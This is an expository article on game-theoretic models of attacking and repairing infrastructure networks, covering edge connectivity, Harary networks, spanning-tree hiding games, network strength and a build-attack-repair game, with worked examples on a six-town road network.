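# Attack and repair games on infrastructure networks

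## The network, the attacker and the operator

Attack and repair games are mathematical models of a contest between an operator and an attacker over a network, such as a power grid, a data network, or a system of roads or pipelines. The operator, whom researchers also call the defender, the designer or the repairer, builds the network, protects it and restores it after damage. The attacker removes or blocks parts of it, usually at some cost, to harm the service it provides. The models combine graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines between them, with game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Real contests of this kind can go on for years, as the strikes on Ukraine's power grid and the repairs after them have shown.

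### Six towns and eight links

A network consists of nodes and links. In a power grid, the nodes are power stations and substations and the links are transmission lines. In a road network, the nodes are towns and the links are roads. In an example with six towns, A to F, roads join A, B and C in a triangle and D, E and F in another. Two more roads connect the triangles, one from B to D and one from C to E, for a total of eight links. A node's degree is the number of links it has, so A and F have degree two and the other four towns have degree three.

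This network is connected, meaning that a traveller can get from any town to any other. If the attacker cuts both crossings, the network splits into two components, ABC and DEF. A component is a group of nodes that can all reach one another but cannot reach any node outside the group. One new link between ABC and DEF would reconnect the network. If the attacker also cuts both of A's roads, the operator needs at least two links to rejoin the resulting three components.

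A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all n nodes of a network using only n − 1 links, the fewest possible. The six-town network contains thirty spanning trees, each with five links. The roads AB, BC, BD, DE and EF form one of them. Losing any link of a spanning tree splits it in two, but many networks still run on one. Bridged Ethernet does because loops would let messages circulate forever, and its spare links sit idle until something fails.

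Edge connectivity is the smallest number of links whose removal disconnects the network. Here it is 2, and the attacker has three ways to disconnect the network with two cuts: remove both of A's roads, both of F's, or both crossings. A ninth road from A to F would give every town three roads and raise the edge connectivity to 3.

The number describes only the worst case, and it can hide a lot. A plain ring through the six towns also has edge connectivity 2 and needs just six links, the fewest possible, which makes it an example of what graph theorists call a Harary network. But in the ring any two cuts disconnect something. In the eight-link network, only 3 of the 28 possible pairs of cuts do. (A finer measure, network strength, compares the number of links removed with the number of extra components created.)

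### Robustness and resilience

Whether the six-town network is robust depends on which property and which disturbances we consider. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, follow earlier work by David Alderson and John Doyle in defining robustness as the insensitivity of some property of a system to some set of disturbances. In the literature they reviewed, some researchers found that denser networks were more robust and others found the opposite. They trace many of these apparent contradictions to studies that considered different properties or disturbances. If the property is that everyone can reach everyone, the six-town network is robust to the loss of any one link and fragile to the loss of two.

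Robustness in this sense concerns how well the network holds up before anybody repairs it. Resilience also covers how much service comes back and how fast. Engineers usually draw it as a curve of service over time, which runs level, drops when the attack comes, stays low for a while and climbs as repairs take effect. Many papers call this a resilience curve, though *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the vertical axis shows performance. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) measures robustness by the depth of the initial drop and the quality of recovery by the time service takes to climb back.

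Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, give the curve a set of exact measures. With Q_t for the service at time t and Q_max for normal service, the total loss is

L = Σ (1 − Q_t / Q_max), summed from the failure to the recovery.

This is the area between the curve and the level it should have kept. They also record the deepest drop and any deficit that remains once the system has settled, since some networks never fully recover.

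In the six-town network, a deeper drop in service can have a smaller area, meaning less total service lost over time. Service here is the share of the fifteen town pairs that can still reach each other. Cutting both crossings leaves six pairs connected, so service falls to 40 percent. If the operator reopens one crossing after three hours, the loss is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 hours of full service. Cutting off town A instead leaves ten pairs connected, so service falls only to 67 percent. But if A's roads run through difficult terrain and the repair takes six hours, the loss is 6 × 1/3 = 2 hours, more than from cutting both crossings.

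Most of the games simplify this picture. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure Network* (Chen, Touati and Zhu, 2019) treats service as all or nothing, with the network either connected or disconnected. It scales the period to length 1 and writes τ_R for the recovery time, the share of the period between the attack and the repair. If the attack disconnects the network and the operator then repairs it, the curve has a rectangular notch of full depth and width τ_R, so the area lost is τ_R. If the network stays connected after the attack, there is no notch.

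Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015) also draw a "resilience curve" in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, but theirs has no time axis and plots the worst damage an attacker can do against the number of components lost. As Schwarze and colleagues use the terms, that curve measures robustness rather than resilience.

### Why aim matters

If two of the eight roads fail at random, as in a storm, the chance that some town can no longer reach another is 3 in 28, about 11 percent. An attacker who has a map and can cut two roads can always cause this.

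The gap can be much wider in large networks where a few nodes, the hubs, have very many links. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, describe these as "robust-yet-fragile". A random failure will probably hit one of the many minor nodes, and the hubs keep the network connected. The network breaks apart quickly when an attacker removes the hubs. Networks whose nodes all have similar degrees respond similarly to accidents and attacks because they have no hubs to target.

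Alderson and colleagues show the same thing and include costs. They invented a fuel network of sixteen nodes and designed it so that no single broken link cuts off any node, a standard known as N−1 reliability. Delivering all the fuel costs 25 dollars. After the worst single break, the operator can still supply every node by rerouting, which raises the cost to 33 dollars. The worst pair of breaks leaves five nodes without fuel and raises the cost to 62 dollars, including penalties for missed deliveries. The most harmful single link is hard to guess by eye. One link carries 40 percent of the fuel, but losing a different one costs slightly more.

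For accidents, analysts can estimate the probability of each failure from weather records or breakdown statistics and weight the damage by it. Alderson and colleagues caution against using this method for deliberate attacks, citing the US National Research Council's criticism of using probabilities to model intelligent, goal-directed terrorists. Unlike a storm, an attacker reacts to the defence, so the probability of an attack on a given link depends on what the operator protects, and the most likely target stops being the most likely once it is fortified.

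The two sides also have unequal tasks. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models the extreme case, in which a defender must secure every one of n weak points while the attacker needs only one. Spare links make a network less lopsided, because the attacker has to break several links at once. In either case, the best defence depends on the expected attack and the best attack depends on the defence, a mutual dependence that game theory can analyse.

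### Two links and one cut

In a small example, two parallel links, one northern and one southern, join two towns. The operator sends all its traffic over one link and the attacker cuts one. The attacker's payoff is 1 if it cuts the link in use and 0 if it cuts the idle one. The operator loses whatever the attacker scores, so their payoffs always add up to zero and the game is zero-sum. The game would be equivalent if the payoffs added up to some other fixed number. In *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026), for example, the operator's payoff is the number of nodes that survive and the attacker's is the number that don't, so each node gained by one side is lost by the other.

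When both sides choose in secret, an operator that always uses the northern link will be caught, because the attacker will learn to cut that link. If the operator instead uses the northern link with probability p, an attacker who cuts north hits with probability p, and one who cuts south hits with probability 1 − p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the operator should make the larger one as small as possible by setting p = 1/2. The attacker should also cut each link half the time, since any uneven pattern would let the operator avoid more than half of the cuts.

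A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with chosen probabilities. If each side here chooses by flipping a coin, their strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The attacker then hits half the time, so the value of the game, the result that each side can guarantee whatever the other does, is 1/2. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this pattern of payoffs hide-and-seek, or matching pennies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has such a value. In *Wiretapping a hidden network*, Aziz, Lachish and colleagues (2009) apply the theorem to networks of any shape, where one side picks a link and the other secretly picks a set of links that connects all the nodes.

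Gueye, Walrand and Anantharam, in *How to Choose Communication Links in an Adversarial Environment?*, analyse the same two-link network when one link costs the operator more to run. If the northern link costs 0.2 extra, the operator still uses each link half the time at equilibrium, even though the southern link is cheaper. The attacker cuts the northern link 40 percent of the time and the southern one 60 percent. The operator's expected loss is then 0.4 + 0.2 on the northern link and 0.6 on the southern one, so it has no reason to prefer either. It must still use them equally, because otherwise the attacker would do better by always cutting the one it used more.

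They also include a cost for each attack. If a cut costs the attacker 0.6, its expected payoff against an operator that chooses a link by coin flip is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it does not attack. The operator must still randomize, because if it always chose the same link, the attacker could gain 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 from a cut and would attack.

If the attacker sees which link is in use before it cuts, it hits that link every time, and the value rises from 1/2 to 1. If the attacker cuts first and the operator sees the damage before choosing a link, the value drops to 0. All three versions have the same towns, links and number of cuts, and differ only in what each player knows when it chooses. The first thing to check in any paper on these games is therefore its assumption about information.

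### Reasoning from the last move

When the sides move in turn and see each other's moves, the game can be solved by backward induction. This means finding the best last move in every situation that could arise, then the best move before it given that reply, and so on back to the first move.

The two-link example can also show this, once the operator can respond to a cut. With payoffs like those Chen and colleagues use, the operator gets the share of the period in which the towns are connected, minus its costs, and the attacker gets the share in which they are cut off, minus its own costs. Because each side bears its own costs, the game is no longer zero-sum. Halfway through the period, the attacker, who can see which link is in use, may cut it at a cost of 0.25. The operator can then switch to the other link, which takes 0.2 of the period and costs 0.1.

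After a cut, the operator will switch to the idle link, because switching restores service for the remaining 0.3 of the period at a cost of 0.1. The attacker can anticipate this and see that a cut would separate the towns for only 0.2 of the period, which doesn't cover its cost of 0.25. The attacker therefore doesn't attack, and the idle link protects the towns without carrying any traffic.

The outcome reverses if the cost of switching rises to 0.4. Switching then costs more than the 0.3 it recovers, so after a cut the operator would leave the towns disconnected, and the attacker would gain 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

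The operator might try to deter an attack by announcing that it will switch regardless. If the attacker believes this, it stays away and the threat is never tested. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own plan, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. But the threat is a bluff, because an operator that actually faced a cut would not want to carry it out. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring each side's strategy to be a best reply at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Backward induction finds exactly these equilibria, and Chen and colleagues use it to solve their game of building, attacking and repairing.

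### The families of models

Published models use larger networks and vary what the attacker and operator can do. In some, such as the one by Alderson and colleagues, the attacker strikes and the operator reroutes over what is left. In others, the operator can restore lost connections. In *Dynamic Resilient Network Games with Applications to Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2020), the attacker blocks radio links with interference and the operator restores some of them with stronger signals. When the jamming stops, every blocked link returns and the next round begins.

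| Family of models | Who moves when | What each side sees | Can lost links come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a fixed network (Aziz and colleagues; Gueye and colleagues) | Both at once, one time | Both know the map; neither sees the other's choice | No |
| Designing for later repair (Chen and colleagues) | Operator builds, attacker cuts, operator rebuilds | Everything, including costs and timing | Yes, at a price per link |
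| Repeated jamming (Nugraha and colleagues) | Attacker jams, operator responds, round after round | Both know the network and each other's energy limits | Some during the attack, all once it stops |
| Turn-by-turn rebuilding | Attacker removes, operator adds, in alternation | Both see the current network | The operator answers each loss with new links |
| Shielding (*Modelling Network Resilience*) | Operator protects nodes, attacker strikes nodes; either may go first | The later mover sees the earlier choice | No |
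| Networks that carry flow (Alderson and colleagues) | Attacker breaks links, operator reroutes; some versions add an earlier round of hardening | Attacker knows the whole system; operator sees the damage | No, the operator works with what is left |

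## Cutting a network that cannot be repaired

In the simplest contest, the operator builds a network once, the attacker studies it and cuts up to k links, and nobody repairs anything. The operator wants the network to stay connected whichever links the attacker picks. If every link costs the same, the operator's problem is to find the network with the fewest links that passes this test. (An operator that can rebuild afterwards may do better with fewer links.)

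### The fewest links that survive k cuts

An attacker with k cuts can isolate any node that has k links or fewer, so every node needs at least k + 1. Over n nodes that makes (k + 1)n link ends. Each link has two ends, so the operator has to build at least

(k + 1)n / 2 links, rounded up.

With ten nodes, the formula gives 10 links for one cut, 15 for two and 20 for three. For k = 0, where the network only has to start connected, it gives 5, which is too low. Five links can join the ten nodes in pairs, but connecting them all takes a spanning tree, which has 9 links.

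A network can be easy to split even when every node has enough links. Suppose the operator links every pair of nodes within two groups of five, then adds one link between the groups. Every node has at least four links and the network has 21 in total, but cutting the link between the groups splits it in half. The links also have to be in the right places, and a Harary network achieves this with the fewest links possible.

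To build a network that survives a given number of cuts, the operator puts the ten nodes on a circle. Linking each node to its two neighbours makes a ring of 10 links, which survives any one cut. Adding a link between each node and the one directly opposite brings the total to 15 links, and the network then survives any two cuts. To survive any three cuts, the operator leaves out the links across the circle and links each node to the nearest two nodes on each side, which takes 20 links.

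To disconnect the 15-link network, the attacker has to divide the nodes into two sides and cut every link between them. If each side is an unbroken arc of the circle, this takes two cuts in the ring. The smaller arc has at most five nodes, so the node opposite each of them is on the other side, and the attacker needs at least one more cut for each, for a total of at least three. If the sides are not unbroken arcs, the ring alone takes at least four cuts.

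In the 20-link network, the links that skip a node form two smaller rings, one through the even-numbered nodes and one through the odd-numbered nodes. An attacker that divides both smaller rings needs two cuts in each, plus at least two in the outer ring. If it divides only one, say the even ring, it needs two cuts there and two more for each even node that it separates from the odd ones. If it divides neither, it has to separate all the even nodes from all the odd ones, which takes ten cuts. The attacker therefore needs at least four cuts to split the network, and it can do this by isolating a single node.

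When n and k + 1 are both odd, the link ends can't pair up exactly, so one node gets an extra link. For example, nine nodes that must stay connected after two cuts need 14 links.

Frank Harary published the general result in 1962. Fulkerson and Shapley had already worked out the count for link removal in 1961, in *Minimal k-Arc-Connected Graphs*, but they held the paper back when they learned that Harary was about to solve a more general problem. Their proof is still useful because it shows how to enlarge a network without rebuilding it. To add an eleventh node to the 20-link network, the operator removes two links that share no node and connects the new node to their four ends, which brings the total to 22, again the minimum. Any division of the old nodes that crossed a removed link now crosses at least one of the two links that replaced it, so the attacker needs as many cuts as before.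 This method can fail when every node has an odd number of links, so Fulkerson and Shapley add two nodes at a time in that case.

If every node in a network of n nodes is linked to at least n/2 others, an attacker can always disconnect the network with as few cuts as possible by isolating the node with the fewest links. The number of cuts needed therefore depends only on how many links that node has, not on how the links are placed.

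All of this depends on links having equal prices. If prices differ, finding the cheapest connected network is easy, but finding the cheapest one that survives even one cut is much harder. Fulkerson and Shapley point out that this problem includes deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

Harary networks resist the loss of nodes just as well. Lecture notes from Dartmouth give Hassler Whitney's 1932 theorem that the number of nodes an attacker must remove to disconnect a network is never more than its edge connectivity, which is never more than its smallest degree. In a Harary network all three numbers are equal. The minimum link count in Weisstein's *Harary Graph* is the one for surviving node removals, so an operator needs no extra links to protect against both kinds of attack.

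### Hubs, halves and spreading damage

Edge connectivity measures how hard it is to cut off any part of a network, however small. It does not measure how much the attacker can cut off with a few more cuts. The 20-link design extended to 10,000 nodes has 20,000 links and still stays connected after any three cuts. But six cuts, three at each of two opposite points on the circle, split it into halves of 5,000 nodes. Removing four nodes, two neighbours at each point, also splits it in half.

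Physicists have mostly studied how much of a network stays connected. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had its links placed at random, and the other was scale-free, with a few hubs. They removed nodes either at random or in order of degree, starting with the most connected.

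Removing 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change the average distance between nodes, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. Under this targeted attack, the scale-free network broke into small fragments once about 18 percent of the nodes were gone. The random network broke up at about 28 percent, and it made little difference whether nodes were removed at random or by number of links. A map of the Internet from that time, with 6,209 nodes, broke up after a targeted attack on only about 3 percent of them.

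The random network is thus far harder to break in half than the Harary network of the same size. But it is worse by the standard of the previous section, because with an average of four links per node, chance alone leaves nearly 200 nodes with no links. The random network would therefore suit an operator that has to keep most of the system running, but not one that has to serve every customer.

Removing hubs one by one is only one kind of attack. In a localised attack, the damage starts at one node and spreads to its neighbours, then to theirs, as in a flood or an earthquake. *Impact of Seed Node Position on Network Robustness Under Localized Attacks* (Chujyo, Liu and Toriumi, 2026) examines whether the starting point matters and whether a map of the network can be used to predict the damage. Most earlier studies used random starting points and averaged the results.

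In a scale-free network of 100 nodes, robustness, or how well the network held together, had almost no correlation with the starting node's number of links (0.14) or its betweenness (0.04), which measures how many shortest routes pass through the node. An index that counts the links destroyed as the damage spreads, giving more weight to early losses, was a much better predictor. Its correlation with robustness was −0.91, meaning that high scores went with heavy damage. In networks of 10,000 nodes, the correlation weakened to −0.57.

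In some networks, the choice of starting point makes little difference to the damage. When attacks on a 1,000-node scale-free network started from the tenth of nodes with the highest scores, the largest component held 41.6 percent of the original nodes, averaged over the whole removal, compared with 42.2 percent for random starting points. On a power grid with 494 nodes the gap was wider, 26 percent against 30. On that grid, and in artificial networks where nodes link only to others nearby, a simple measure of how central the starting node is did slightly better than the new index. This is a limitation because real grids and roads are also laid out in space. Chujyo and colleagues also measure distance in links rather than kilometres, and they ignore the flows that the network carries.

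The ring-like Harary network holds up well against damage that spreads from one node, because the damage removes an arc of the circle and leaves the rest connected, although four well-chosen removals would split the same network in half.

### Hiding the links in use

So far the attacker has needed only a map of the network. But an operator that doesn't use all its links at once can hide which ones it is using, as in the example of the two towns with two parallel links. Gueye and colleagues extend that example to a network of any shape. The operator picks a spanning tree to carry its traffic and the attacker picks one link to cut, both secretly and at the same time. The payoffs stay the same, except that a hit now means cutting a link of the tree. For now, attacks have no cost.

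A ring of six nodes has six spanning trees, each leaving out one link. If the operator leaves out a link at random, every link is in use with probability 5/6, so the attacker can't hit more often than that. If the attacker cuts a link at random, it hits with probability 5/6 whichever tree the operator uses. The value of the game is therefore 5/6.

On other networks the attacker can often do better by concentrating on some of the links. Suppose it picks a set E of links and cuts one of them at random. Removing all of E would leave some number of components, c(E). The operator's tree has to join those components together, and it can only do this with links from E, so it uses at least c(E) − 1 of them. The attacker therefore hits with probability at least

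(c(E) − 1) / |E|,

where |E| is the number of links in the set. The attacker's best choice is the set that makes this fraction largest, which Gueye and colleagues call a critical set. Network strength is the same fraction turned upside down and made as small as possible: the number of links removed per extra component created. So the attacker can guarantee itself a score of 1 divided by the strength.

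The operator can hold the attacker to exactly this score. The proof uses a theorem that William Tutte and Crispin Nash-Williams published independently in 1961. Under this theorem, a network contains t spanning trees that share no links if, for every way of dividing its nodes into groups, at least t(p − 1) links run between the groups, where p is the number of groups.

Suppose the strength is a fraction *a*/*b*. By the definition of strength, at least (*a*/*b*)(*p* − 1) links run between any *p* groups. Replacing each link with *b* identical copies leaves at least *a*(*p* − 1) copies between the groups, so by the theorem the enlarged network contains *a* spanning trees that share no copy. The operator picks one of these trees at random and uses the corresponding original links. Each original link has only *b* copies, so it appears in at most *b* of the *a* trees, and the attacker's chance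 of hitting is at most *b*/*a* whichever link it cuts. The attacker can also guarantee *b*/*a*, so the value of the game is 1 divided by the network strength.

### The game on small networks

The six-town network, with its two triangles and two crossings, has strength 8/5. Removing all eight links turns one component into six, which gives the attacker 5/8. Smaller sets give the attacker less; the two crossings, for instance, form a minimum cut but give only 1/2. An attacker that could cut two links at once would choose a minimum cut, but one that can cut only one link and cannot see the target should spread its attack over the whole network.

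The operator needs a way of choosing trees that uses every road with probability 5/8. It can do this by picking one of these eight trees at random:

| Tree | Roads in use | Idle roads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AC, BC, CE, DF, EF | AB, DE, BD |
| 2 | AB, BC, CE, DE, EF | AC, DF, BD |
| 3 | AB, AC, CE, DE, DF | BC, EF, BD |
| 4 | AC, BC, BD, DF, EF | AB, DE, CE |
| 5 | AB, BC, BD, DE, EF | AC, DF, CE |
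| 6 | AB, AC, BD, DE, DF | BC, EF, CE |
| 7 | AC, BD, CE, DE, DF | AB, BC, EF |
| 8 | AB, BC, BD, CE, EF | AC, DE, DF |

Each road appears in exactly five of the eight trees. Picking at random from all thirty spanning trees would be worse, because each crossing appears in 21 of them, and an attacker who cut one would hit the chosen tree 70 percent of the time instead of 62.5 percent.

In the complete network on four nodes, every pair of nodes has a link, six in all. Removing all six creates three extra components, so the attacker can guarantee 3/6 = 1/2, and no smaller set does better. The operator's best reply is simple. The six links divide into two spanning trees with no link in common, so it can flip a coin between them. (Pairs of separate trees matter again in games where the operator answers each lost link in turn.)

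A bridge is a link whose removal disconnects the network. Every spanning tree has to use it, so the attacker always hits by cutting it and the value of the game is 1. Albin, Kottegoda and Poggi-Corradini prove in *Spanning tree modulus for secure broadcast games* (2019) that an equilibrium in which neither side randomizes exists if and only if the network has a bridge. Without one, no fixed pair of choices is stable, for the same reason as with the two parallel links.

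The value also measures how well the operator has placed its links. A spanning tree has n − 1 links, so an attacker that cuts one of the m links at random hits the tree with probability (n − 1)/m, and no network with n nodes and m links can have a lower value. Harary networks in which every node has the same degree d reach this limit. If such a network is split into p groups of nodes, at least d links leave each group, so at least dp/2 links run between the groups. The number of links cut per extra component is therefore smallest when every node is its own group, which makes the whole network a critical set. For ten nodes, the value is 9/10 with 10 links, 3/5 with 15 and 9/20 with 20. The networks that survive the most cuts when nothing is hidden are therefore also the ones in which a hidden tree is least likely to be hit.

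A network with more links can be easier to attack if the links are poorly placed. Suppose the operator joins a complete four-node network to a triangle at one shared node, giving six nodes and nine links. The attacker can cut one of the triangle's three links at random and hit with probability 2/3. The six-town network limits the attacker to 5/8 with only eight links, and adding a ninth between A and F would lower the value to 5/9.

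### When an attack costs something

Gueye and colleagues carry the attack cost of the two-link example over to any network, with a cost μ(e) for cutting link e. A set of links is now worth attacking only if the extra components outweigh the cost, so the attacker looks for the set with the largest value of

θ(E) = (c(E) − 1 − μ(E)) / |E|,

where μ(E) is the total cost of cutting every link in E. If the largest θ is positive, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker cuts a random link from the critical set and expects a net gain of θ. The operator then uses the expensive links more than the cheap ones, so that on every link in the set the chance of a hit minus the cost comes to θ. If the largest θ is negative, the attacker stays away, as long as the operator keeps randomizing so that it uses no link more often than the cost of cutting it.

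Suppose every road in the six-town network costs the same amount to cut. The attacker nets 5/8 minus that cost. A cost of 0.1 or 0.5 doesn't help the operator, because the attacker still attacks and hits 5/8 of the time. Once the cost passes 5/8, the attacks stop and the operator's loss drops to zero.

With unequal costs, the attacker's gain and the operator's loss can move in opposite directions. One example is a square of four nodes with one diagonal. In one version, the two links at one corner each cost 0.25 to cut and the others cost 0.5 or more. The attacker then targets only those two links, hits half the time and has a net gain of 0.25. In another version, the costs are closer together, between 0.25 and 0.5, and the attacker does best by spreading its attack over all five links. Its net gain falls to 0.2, but the operator is worse off because the attacker hits 60 percent of the time.

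If the largest θ is exactly zero, the attacker neither gains nor loses by attacking. In one such case on the same square, the operator may lose 0, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on what the attacker chooses to do. A rival firm that also wants to cause harm would choose the most damaging attack, while a thief interested only in profit would probably not attack. The operator can't determine from the game which kind of attacker it faces.

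An operator that can make its links harder to cut can use the same formula to work out how much protection is enough. To deter every attack, the cost of cutting any set of links must be at least the number of extra components this would create. Cutting every road in the six-town network creates five extra components, so the costs must total at least 5. The operator could give every road a cost of 5/8, or it could raise the cost to 1 on the five roads of a single tree, use that tree all the time and leave the other three roads unprotected. Both plans need the same total, but the second doesn't rely on secrecy. If the links already differ in cost, finding the cheapest way to reinforce them is harder. William Cunningham solved a version of that problem in 1985, in the paper that also showed how to compute network strength.

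### Computing the strength

Trying every set of links works for a network of eight links, which has 255 sets, but a network of 100 links has more than 10³⁰. The number of steps in Cunningham's method grows only as a polynomial in the size of the network.

One way to find the strength is to guess a value s and test it. Each link gets a weight of 1/s. The test is whether the nodes can be divided into groups so that the links between groups weigh less in total than the number of extra components. If they can, the strength is lower than s, and the ratio for that division becomes the next guess. If no such division exists, the guess was right.

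In the six-town network, removing the two crossings creates one extra component, so the first guess is 2 and each link weighs 1/2. All eight links together then weigh 4, which is less than the 5 extra components that removing them would create, so the guess is too high. The new guess is 8/5, and each link weighs 5/8. All eight now weigh exactly 5, the two crossings weigh 1.25 against one extra component, and no other division weighs less than the number of extra components it creates, so the strength is 8/5.

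The test can be done without searching through the enormous number of possible divisions. *Network Reinforcement* (2003) explains that Cunningham reduced it to one minimum-cut calculation for each link, and that Francisco Barahona later reduced this to one for each node. Each calculation finds the lowest-weight set of links that separates two given nodes, which standard algorithms do quickly even on large networks.

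The strength gives the value of the game, but the operator also needs to know how often to use each tree. Albin and colleagues prove that it has an equilibrium strategy in which two trees, drawn independently, share the fewest links on average. This strategy spreads the traffic over the links as evenly as the network allows. On the square with a diagonal, picking from all eight spanning trees with equal probability uses each outer link 5/8 of the time. The most even choice gives slightly more weight to trees that contain the diagonal, and uses every link 3/5 of the time.

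### Wiretaps, matroids and rooted trees

The same mathematics applies when the attacker listens to links instead of cutting them. In the wiretapping game of Aziz and colleagues, the operator may use more links than a tree needs, but still does best with a tree because extra links only give the wiretapper more chances to listen. The value of the game is again 1 divided by the strength.

A wiretapper may have several optimal strategies, and some gain more than others when the operator makes a mistake. Suppose two triangles share a single node. Tapping a random link in one triangle guarantees a 2/3 chance of hitting a link the operator uses, and so does tapping a random link out of all six. But if the operator mistakenly uses all three links of the second triangle, a wiretapper that taps only the first still hits 2/3 of the time, while one that spreads its taps over all six hits 5/6 of the time.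 Aziz and colleagues give a fast way to compute the one strategy that leaves the operator with the fewest equally good replies and then gains as much as possible from the operator's smallest mistake.

According to *Towards a Metric for Communication Network Vulnerability to Attacks*, the techniques used for spanning trees also work when the operator chooses shortest paths or round trips, and when the attacker targets more than one link.

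Another generalization keeps the rules of the game but replaces the network with a matroid, a collection of "independent" sets. Every subset of an independent set is also independent, and any independent set can grow by taking an element from a larger one. Sets of links that contain no loops have both properties, and the largest of them in a connected network are the spanning trees. In the Matroid Base Game, the operator picks a largest independent set and the attacker picks one element, hoping it is in that set. Several known measures of network reliability are special cases of the game's equilibrium payoff.

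Matroids don't fit networks in which every node has to reach one particular place, such as a sensor network that reports to a single gateway. The operator of such a network cares how many nodes a cut separates from the gateway, and a broken link next to the gateway does much more harm than one at the far end. Suppose one node in the ring of six is the gateway and the attacker's score is the number of nodes it cuts off. The attacker should now cut each of the gateway's two links half the time, instead of choosing from all six links. The two arms of the operator's tree contain five nodes between them, so the attacker cuts off 2.5 on average whatever the operator does. The operator can hold the attacker to 2.5 by choosing at random between two trees, one with two nodes on the left arm and three on the right, and the other the reverse.

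*New Polyhedral and Algorithmic Results on Greedoids* (Szeszlér, 2019) extends the same theory to such rooted trees. A tree that grows outward from a gateway breaks one of the matroid rules, because removing a link near the gateway leaves a piece that no longer touches it. Greedoids drop that rule but keep the rule about how sets grow. Szeszlér proves that some of the main results on the Matroid Base Game still hold for a class of greedoids that includes both matroids and rooted trees.

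## Designing the network with later repair in mind

An operator that can repair its network doesn't have to rely on spare links alone. As with the two parallel links, quick repair can leave the attacker with so little to gain that it never strikes. *A Dynamic Game Analysis and Design of Infrastructure Network Protection and Recovery* (Chen, Touati and Zhu, 2017) uses a three-stage game to work out how many links the operator should build before an attack and how many it should leave for later. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure Network* (Chen, Touati and Zhu, 2019) extends the game so that the operator pays for fast repair and the attacker chooses when to strike.

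### Build, attack, repair

At the start of a period of length 1, the network has n nodes and no links. The operator builds some links at a cost of c_D each. At time τ the attacker, who can see the network, cuts as many links as it likes at a cost of c_A each. At time τ + τ_R the operator, who can see the damage, may add links, again at a cost of c_D each. Neither side acts again before the period ends. Both sides know all the costs and times in advance.

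The attack and the repair divide the period into three stretches. Let C₁ be 1 if the network is connected before the attack and 0 if it isn't, and let C₂ and C₃ do the same for the stretch between attack and repair and the stretch after the repair. The payoffs are

U_D = τC₁ + τ_R C₂ + (1 − τ − τ_R)C₃ − c_D × (links built and rebuilt)

U_A = τ(1 − C₁) + τ_R(1 − C₂) + (1 − τ − τ_R)(1 − C₃) − c_A × (links cut)

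As in the two-link example, each side earns its share of the period and pays its own costs. A link cost of 0.05 means that one link costs 5 percent of the value of the period's service.

If c_D is above 1/(n − 1), even a tree costs more than a whole period of service is worth, so the operator builds nothing. If c_A is above 1 − τ, one cut costs more than the attacker could gain in the time left, so it doesn't attack. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker that would only break even attacks, with as many cuts as possible, while an operator that would only break even doesn't build.

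### Working back from the repair

The last move is the easiest to solve. Rejoining the components that an attack has left takes one link fewer than there are components, and it restores service for the remaining time, 1 − τ − τ_R. The operator therefore rebuilds at most

r = (1 − τ − τ_R) / c_D links, rounded down.

The attacker can work this out too, so it has only two kinds of attack worth considering. In a shallow attack, it splits the network with as few cuts as possible, the operator repairs the damage, and the attacker gains τ_R. In a deep attack, it breaks the network into so many components that the operator gives up, and it gains all the remaining time, 1 − τ. Any attack in between takes more cuts than a shallow attack and gains no more.

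The six towns show why the operator has to worry about both. Suppose a road costs 0.1 to build and 0.12 to cut, the attack comes at 0.7, and the repair takes 0.11, which leaves 0.19 of the period. If the operator has built a tree of five roads, the attacker would lose by making a single cut, because the operator would spend 0.1 to regain 0.19, and the attacker would gain only 0.11 from a cut that cost 0.12. But two cuts leave three components, and rejoining them costs 0.2, slightly more than the 0.19 it would recover. The operator therefore leaves the network broken, and the attacker gains 0.3 from cuts that cost 0.24.

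A ring of six roads prevents this. Two cuts leave only two components, which the operator rejoins, and a deep attack would take three cuts and cost 0.36, more than the attacker would gain. The operator's payoff is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, compared with 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the tree. If each cut cost 0.09, however, a deep attack would be worthwhile even against the ring. The operator could then prevent every attack with the original eight-road network, which takes four cuts to break into three components, but its payoff would be 0.2, the same as for the tree after an attack.

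### The five outcomes

The network is either connected or not in each of three stretches, which gives eight conceivable patterns. Three are impossible, because cutting links can't connect a network and adding links can't disconnect one, and the other five are the possible outcomes of the game. In this table, m is the number of links needed to deter every attack.

| Outcome | Links built, cut and rebuilt | Operator's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
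|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | m, 0, 0 | 1 − m·c_D | 0 |
| Cut and repair | n − 1, 1, 1 | 1 − τ_R − n·c_D | τ_R − c_A |
| Cut for good | n − 1, r + 1, 0 | τ − (n − 1)c_D | 1 − τ − (r + 1)c_A |
| Late building | 0, 0, n − 1 | 1 − τ − τ_R − (n − 1)c_D | τ + τ_R |
| No network | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Which of them can occur depends on whether the operator would rebuild the network even if the attacker destroyed every link. Rebuilding takes n − 1 links, so the operator would do it if 1 − τ − τ_R is greater than (n − 1)c_D.

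When that holds, no amount of damage can stop the repair, so the attacker has no reason to cut more links than it takes to split the network. The attacker can gain only τ_R and will make at most k = τ_R / c_A cuts, rounded down. The operator can deter an attack with a Harary network that survives k cuts, or with a tree if k is 0. If the operator doesn't deter the attack, it can build a tree and replace the one link that the attacker cuts. Adding too few spare links for deterrence doesn't help, since the attacker would still split the network.

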